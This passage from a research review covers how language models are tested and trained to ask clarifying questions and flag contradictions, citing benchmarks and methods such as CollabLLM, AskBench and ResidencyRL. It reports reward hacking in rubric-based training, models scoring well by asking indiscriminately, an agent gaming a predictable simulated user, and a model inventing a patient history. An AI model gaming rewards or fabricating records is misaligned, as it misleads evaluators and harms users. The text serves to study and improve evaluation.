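In an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the problems planted in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, and the researchers attribute this to the description often containing both statements. Gaps usually became apparent only once the model started work. Similarly, a model might not notice that the tenant's moving date is missing until it tries to calculate the deadline.

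A test should therefore vary how far apart the statements are and how much inference it takes to notice the conflict. The ibuprofen user's remark about bruising is a harder case than two conflicting dates in one message, so testers should report results for each separately. Readers who know that some accounts contain planted contradictions can also try to find them. If they can spot one just because a sentence is awkward, the writers should revise that sentence.

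The opposite mistake is to make the conflict so subtle that experts disagree about whether it exists. The experts should discuss these cases and drop any they can't settle. A small set of contradictions from real conversations, used with permission, would show whether the planted ones are about as difficult as the ones that users produce by accident.

*ClarifyCodeBench* adapts published programming problems, and a model may have memorized the original well enough to fill in the missing detail. Trinh and colleagues' check for tasks that models can pass without asking would catch many of these cases. Testing with newly written accounts avoids most of the risk.

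### Scores that rise with every question

If a test contains only flawed accounts, a model can score well by always asking questions. Many scoring rules also favour longer replies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1 percent of HealthBench's criteria as rewarding the presence of something and 22.5 percent as rewarding the absence of something. A reply with a dozen questions therefore has more chances to earn points.

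In *iPrefBench*, even the best agent by default asked for just 44.3 percent of the details that only the user could provide, and between 60 and 77 percent of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification step raised both the share of details the agents obtained and their success on the tasks, but more of their questions were unnecessary. A test that measured only details obtained and task success would not show this drawback.

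Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but every HiL-Bench task contains a problem the model should ask about. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would interrupt a user whose request was already clear. Testing the model on intact accounts measures this directly. If it asks about 90 percent of altered accounts and 85 percent of intact ones, it barely distinguishes between them.

Researchers can also score a model's responses to the two accounts as a pair, as *AGENTABSTAIN* does, so a model that always asks scores zero. A model that asks at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent. A score near 25 percent is therefore not evidence of judgment, even if the model's questions are well written.

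The versions with harmless gaps and contradictions expose a model that reacts to any irregularity. Such a model would pass the intact control and correctly flag the tenant's two moving dates, but it would also ask whether the inspection took ten minutes or twenty. Evaluators should therefore keep the results for these harmless versions separate from those for the intact accounts.

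## Training a model to respond well

In the experiments described so far, models missed most gaps and often did not mention contradictions they had noticed. Training is a likely cause, and some researchers have tested this by varying how models are trained. Their results suggest that a common training method leads models to ask questions at the wrong points. Newer methods make models ask more often and sometimes answer better, but they can also make models ask for clarification when a request is already clear.

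### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce replies like the preferred ones.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the tenant. One is a finished letter that gives 3 March as the moving date, and the other asks when the tenant left. The letter looks more helpful. The rater doesn't see the landlord dispute that letter, or the better letter the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models rarely ask clarifying questions, though they call the idea speculation.

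Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had already found some evidence for it. They studied "grounding acts", which people use to check or show that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took conversations led by human teachers, emotional supporters and fundraisers, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each leader's messages. On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act than the humans' messages.

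The researchers then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on whether the model used grounding acts in the same places as people did. Preference training steadily reduced this match. For clarifying questions, the correlation between the amount of training and agreement with people was −0.78. Follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages. Clarifying questions stayed below 1 percent throughout, so the experiment does not show that they became rarer.

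The training data may explain part of this. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones, but those preferences were synthetic, so they don't show what human raters like. Shaikh and colleagues found that grounding acts also became 7 to 12 percent less frequent in Llama models trained on people's preferences, depending on the training method.

Later work supports the explanation about raters. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared two replies to a request for code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user wanted. A judge model that rated only the helpfulness of each reply gave the code the higher score. The question scored much higher when the researchers simulated the next few turns and rated the outcome.

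### Rewarding a question for what follows

Zhang and colleagues changed how preference training compares replies. They used general-knowledge questions with several accepted answers and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users reply to each clarifying question, each with a different answer in mind.
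3. The model answers each user.
4. Each clarifying question, and the direct answer, gets a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.
5. The model trains on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

If half the users mean the women's tournament and half mean the men's, a direct answer can satisfy only half of them, while asking which one they mean can satisfy everyone. Asking can't do better than a correct direct answer if all the users mean the same tournament.

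With Llama 3 8B, a version that could either ask a clarifying question or answer scored 29.1 out of 100 for correct answers, compared with 28.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone. It asked for clarification on 57 percent of inputs, up from 40 percent. The extra requests didn't improve its score on unambiguous questions (35.2 against 35.3).

The gain was larger for a version that always asked, whose score rose from 31.5 to 36.5. The same version scored 30.9 when trained with an ordinary reward model, which judges one reply at a time. Looking ahead therefore helped the model write better questions, but did less to teach it when to ask. With Llama 2, the version that could choose whether to ask was right about whether a question was ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices at the same rate of asking.

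Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations. They score a reply *m* by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the results:

reward(*m*) = average of [task success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + engagement].

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, *λ* sets how heavily length is penalized, and a judge model rates engagement. Suppose that guessing the tenant's date produces a correct letter half the time, while asking for it always produces a correct letter but adds 0.1 to the length penalty. Ignoring engagement, guessing scores 0.5 on average and asking scores 0.9.

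The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, programming and maths, with GPT-4o mini simulating the user. Maths accuracy rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent and the pass rate for code from 9.3 to 13.0 percent, though both remained low. The researchers also tested the model with 201 people writing documents, which few studies of this kind do. Those who used the trained version were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent faster than those who used the original, but some still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

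### Rewarding questions about known gaps

Zhao and colleagues, who built AskBench, also used its format for training, with a separate set of maths and medical questions. The judge model that played the user also scored each turn:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
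| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from their rewards. Qwen2.5 7B produced eight conversations from each starting question, and training made the choices in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

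On questions with missing details, correct answers rose from 33 to 62 percent, and the share of conversations in which the model obtained every detail rose from 21 to 68 percent. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from getting better at medical exams rather than at asking questions, because the trained model also improved from 65 to 94 percent on complete exam questions. The maths results are stronger evidence that learning to ask helped, because accuracy rose from 42 to 73 percent on incomplete problems but barely changed on complete ones (76 to 78 percent).

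The researchers also trained a separate version on questions containing false claims. It corrected all the false claims in 89 percent of conversations, up from 19 percent, but in 46 percent it kept asking questions after it had dealt with them. Its final answers were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the version trained only on missing details.

Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations taught the model to ask for missing details, but it also lowered the model's score on a sample of HealthBench from 0.53 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.61.

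### Practising on patients who hold back

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated medical cases, with conversations of up to 60 turns. In 5,000 of the cases, the patient withholds a decisive fact until the model asks about it specifically. For example, one patient with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". The model has to ask for the pill's name to learn that it is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling.

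Another 2,583 cases test safety, and in some of them the patient conceals an emergency. These patients play down their symptoms, blame them on something harmless and resist going to hospital. At the easiest level they tell the truth when asked a single direct question, while at the hardest they keep up the deception over several turns.

A judge model scores each consultation. The treatment plan counts for a third of the main score and the diagnosis for two ninths, with the rest divided equally among history-taking, communication, record-keeping and style. The model being trained loses points for inventing medical information or, in the safety cases, for missing a danger sign. It also loses points if the conversation goes beyond 30 turns, because without that penalty it asked about every possible symptom.

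The table shows results for 200 new safety cases.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a danger sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

In ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4 to 88.4 percent, which could be due to chance. The typical training conversation grew from about 18 turns to 23. The judge model tended to favour the trained version, but doctors who didn't know which version was which also preferred it in 87.6 percent of 97 comparisons.

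Asking more questions isn't always safer. In one case, a patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack. The original model quickly advised emergency care but invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked about risk factors for ten turns before sending the patient to hospital. Liévin and colleagues say this caused no meaningful delay, but it would have been safer to give the urgent advice first and ask questions afterwards.

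None of the cases tests whether the model avoids needless questions when an account is already complete. The closest evidence comes from an outside test in which models diagnosed complete case descriptions. With training, accuracy rose from 81.3 to 84.5 percent on free-text answers and fell from 94.2 to 93.7 percent on multiple choice. Training therefore didn't noticeably harm diagnosis from complete accounts, but this test doesn't measure needless questions either.

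### Instructions compared with training

A developer can also tell a model to ask questions or point out conflicts. The table compares this with training. Its last row comes from the earlier work on conflicting instructions. The tests differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change to the model | Asked when it should | Asked when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Wu and colleagues | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
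| Training on gaps, Zhao and colleagues | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
| Instruction to ask like an expert, Zhao and colleagues | 65% → 59% | 0% → 0% |
| Instruction to look for conflicts, GPT-4o | 1% → 96% | no figure → 40% |

The training by Wu and colleagues roughly tripled both useful and needless questions. If 5 percent of requests were unclear, their model would ask about 26 useful and 263 needless questions per 1,000 requests, compared with 8 and 91 before training. The 38 percent in the second row is very uncertain, because the published rates fit a test with only eight clear requests, three of which got a needless question. But a rise in needless questions is to be expected, because every training question had something missing, so the model was never trained on one it should answer immediately.

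Instructing a model to ask questions can make it ask many more without improving when it asks them. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-up questions. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages, compared with 28 percent for people. Clarifying questions rose from none to about 1 percent, but their timing agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict.

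Wu and colleagues compared instructing a model with training it. The instruction raised maths accuracy from 11.0 to 12.5 percent, less than a third of the gain from training. In the study with people, the trained version was 15.6 percent faster to use than the instructed one, which implies that the instruction slowed people down by about 6 percent. One participant complained that the instructed version "asked me the same questions over and over."

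More complicated instructions can make a model's replies worse. *StateWise* (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to list which of the user's requirements still applied before each reply. The lists were right only 0.3 percent of the time, and the replies followed the requirements less well than they did without this instruction. Without training or outside software, a small model may therefore be unable to keep the list of confirmed and disputed facts suggested earlier.

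Instructions are still easy to change. A medical service might accept many needless questions from its model to catch more of the dangerous gaps in users' accounts, while a recipe service probably wouldn't.

### How training goes wrong

Rewarding a model for asking questions can teach it to ask questions that only look good. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about pictures, bases part of its reward on whether a question follows a typical clarifying pattern and contains a relevant keyword. In the tenant's case, "Could you clarify the date of the inspection?" might meet both conditions without helping to establish when the tenant left. Other parts of the reward check relevance, which limits the problem.

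*Asking What Matters* (2026), a method for programming tasks, screens out sets of questions that are too generic or that the request already answers. It then scores whether the user could answer the rest and whether the answers would matter. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it gains and also rewards the final answer. The question reward works only if the model sometimes asks during training, because otherwise there are no questions to reward.

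Training also needs to penalize a model for declining answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Without this penalty, the model did best on unanswerable questions, but it wrongly declined many more answerable ones and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

A model can also learn the habits of one simulated user. If the simulated tenant always lists every date when the model writes "Tell me more", the model has no reason to learn to ask a more specific question. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found a similar problem when an agent was trained with a very predictable simulated user. The agent's training rewards kept rising while its real ability declined. More varied replies from the simulated user reduced the problem.

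The choice of simulated user also affects how well the trained model performs. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained agents with a simulated user built from human conversations. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when nine other models played the user in the tests. Zhang and colleagues also used different simulated users for training and testing. Zhao and colleagues used the same judge model for both, although their main result held with another judge.

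### Training on contradictory facts

Most of these methods train models on missing information. Zhang and colleagues used ambiguous questions, Wu and colleagues used goals that the simulated user reveals gradually, and Zhao and colleagues used missing details in their main version. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also trains only on missing information, but it rewards conditional answers as well as clarifying questions.

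Liévin and colleagues went further by including patients who mislead the doctor and may contradict an earlier statement when the truth comes out. But their software corrected or discarded inconsistent cases before training, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model tells a patient that two statements conflict.

The version that Zhao and colleagues trained on false claims comes closer, since it has to point out the error before answering. However, the model can correct a false claim about a drug from its own knowledge, and that knowledge does not help with the ibuprofen user's two statements.

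*ReCon* (2026) trains a model on passages that support different answers to the same question. It rewards the model for giving one target answer, so a model that silently picks the right passage scores as well as one that also mentions the conflict. None of these methods trains a model to flag two conflicting statements from a user when only the user can say which is right.

Such training would need many contradictions, and developers would probably have to plant them. A model might then learn to recognise signs of planting, for example by flagging any sentence that seems out of place. Chen and colleagues used a model to write their test requests and instructed it to avoid obvious contradictions. It was not to ask directly for both a thing and its opposite, but to choose goals that conflict only once the reader pictures the situation. This makes the contradictions subtler, but requests written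 from a single set of instructions could still share a recognisable style.

A better training set could reuse the versions of the tenant's account from the previous section. It would reward the model for answering the complete and harmless versions without asking a question. For the version with conflicting dates, the reward would depend on both the final letter and whether the model pointed out the conflict to the tenant. Having several models write the accounts would make it harder for the trained model to learn the style of the planted contradictions.
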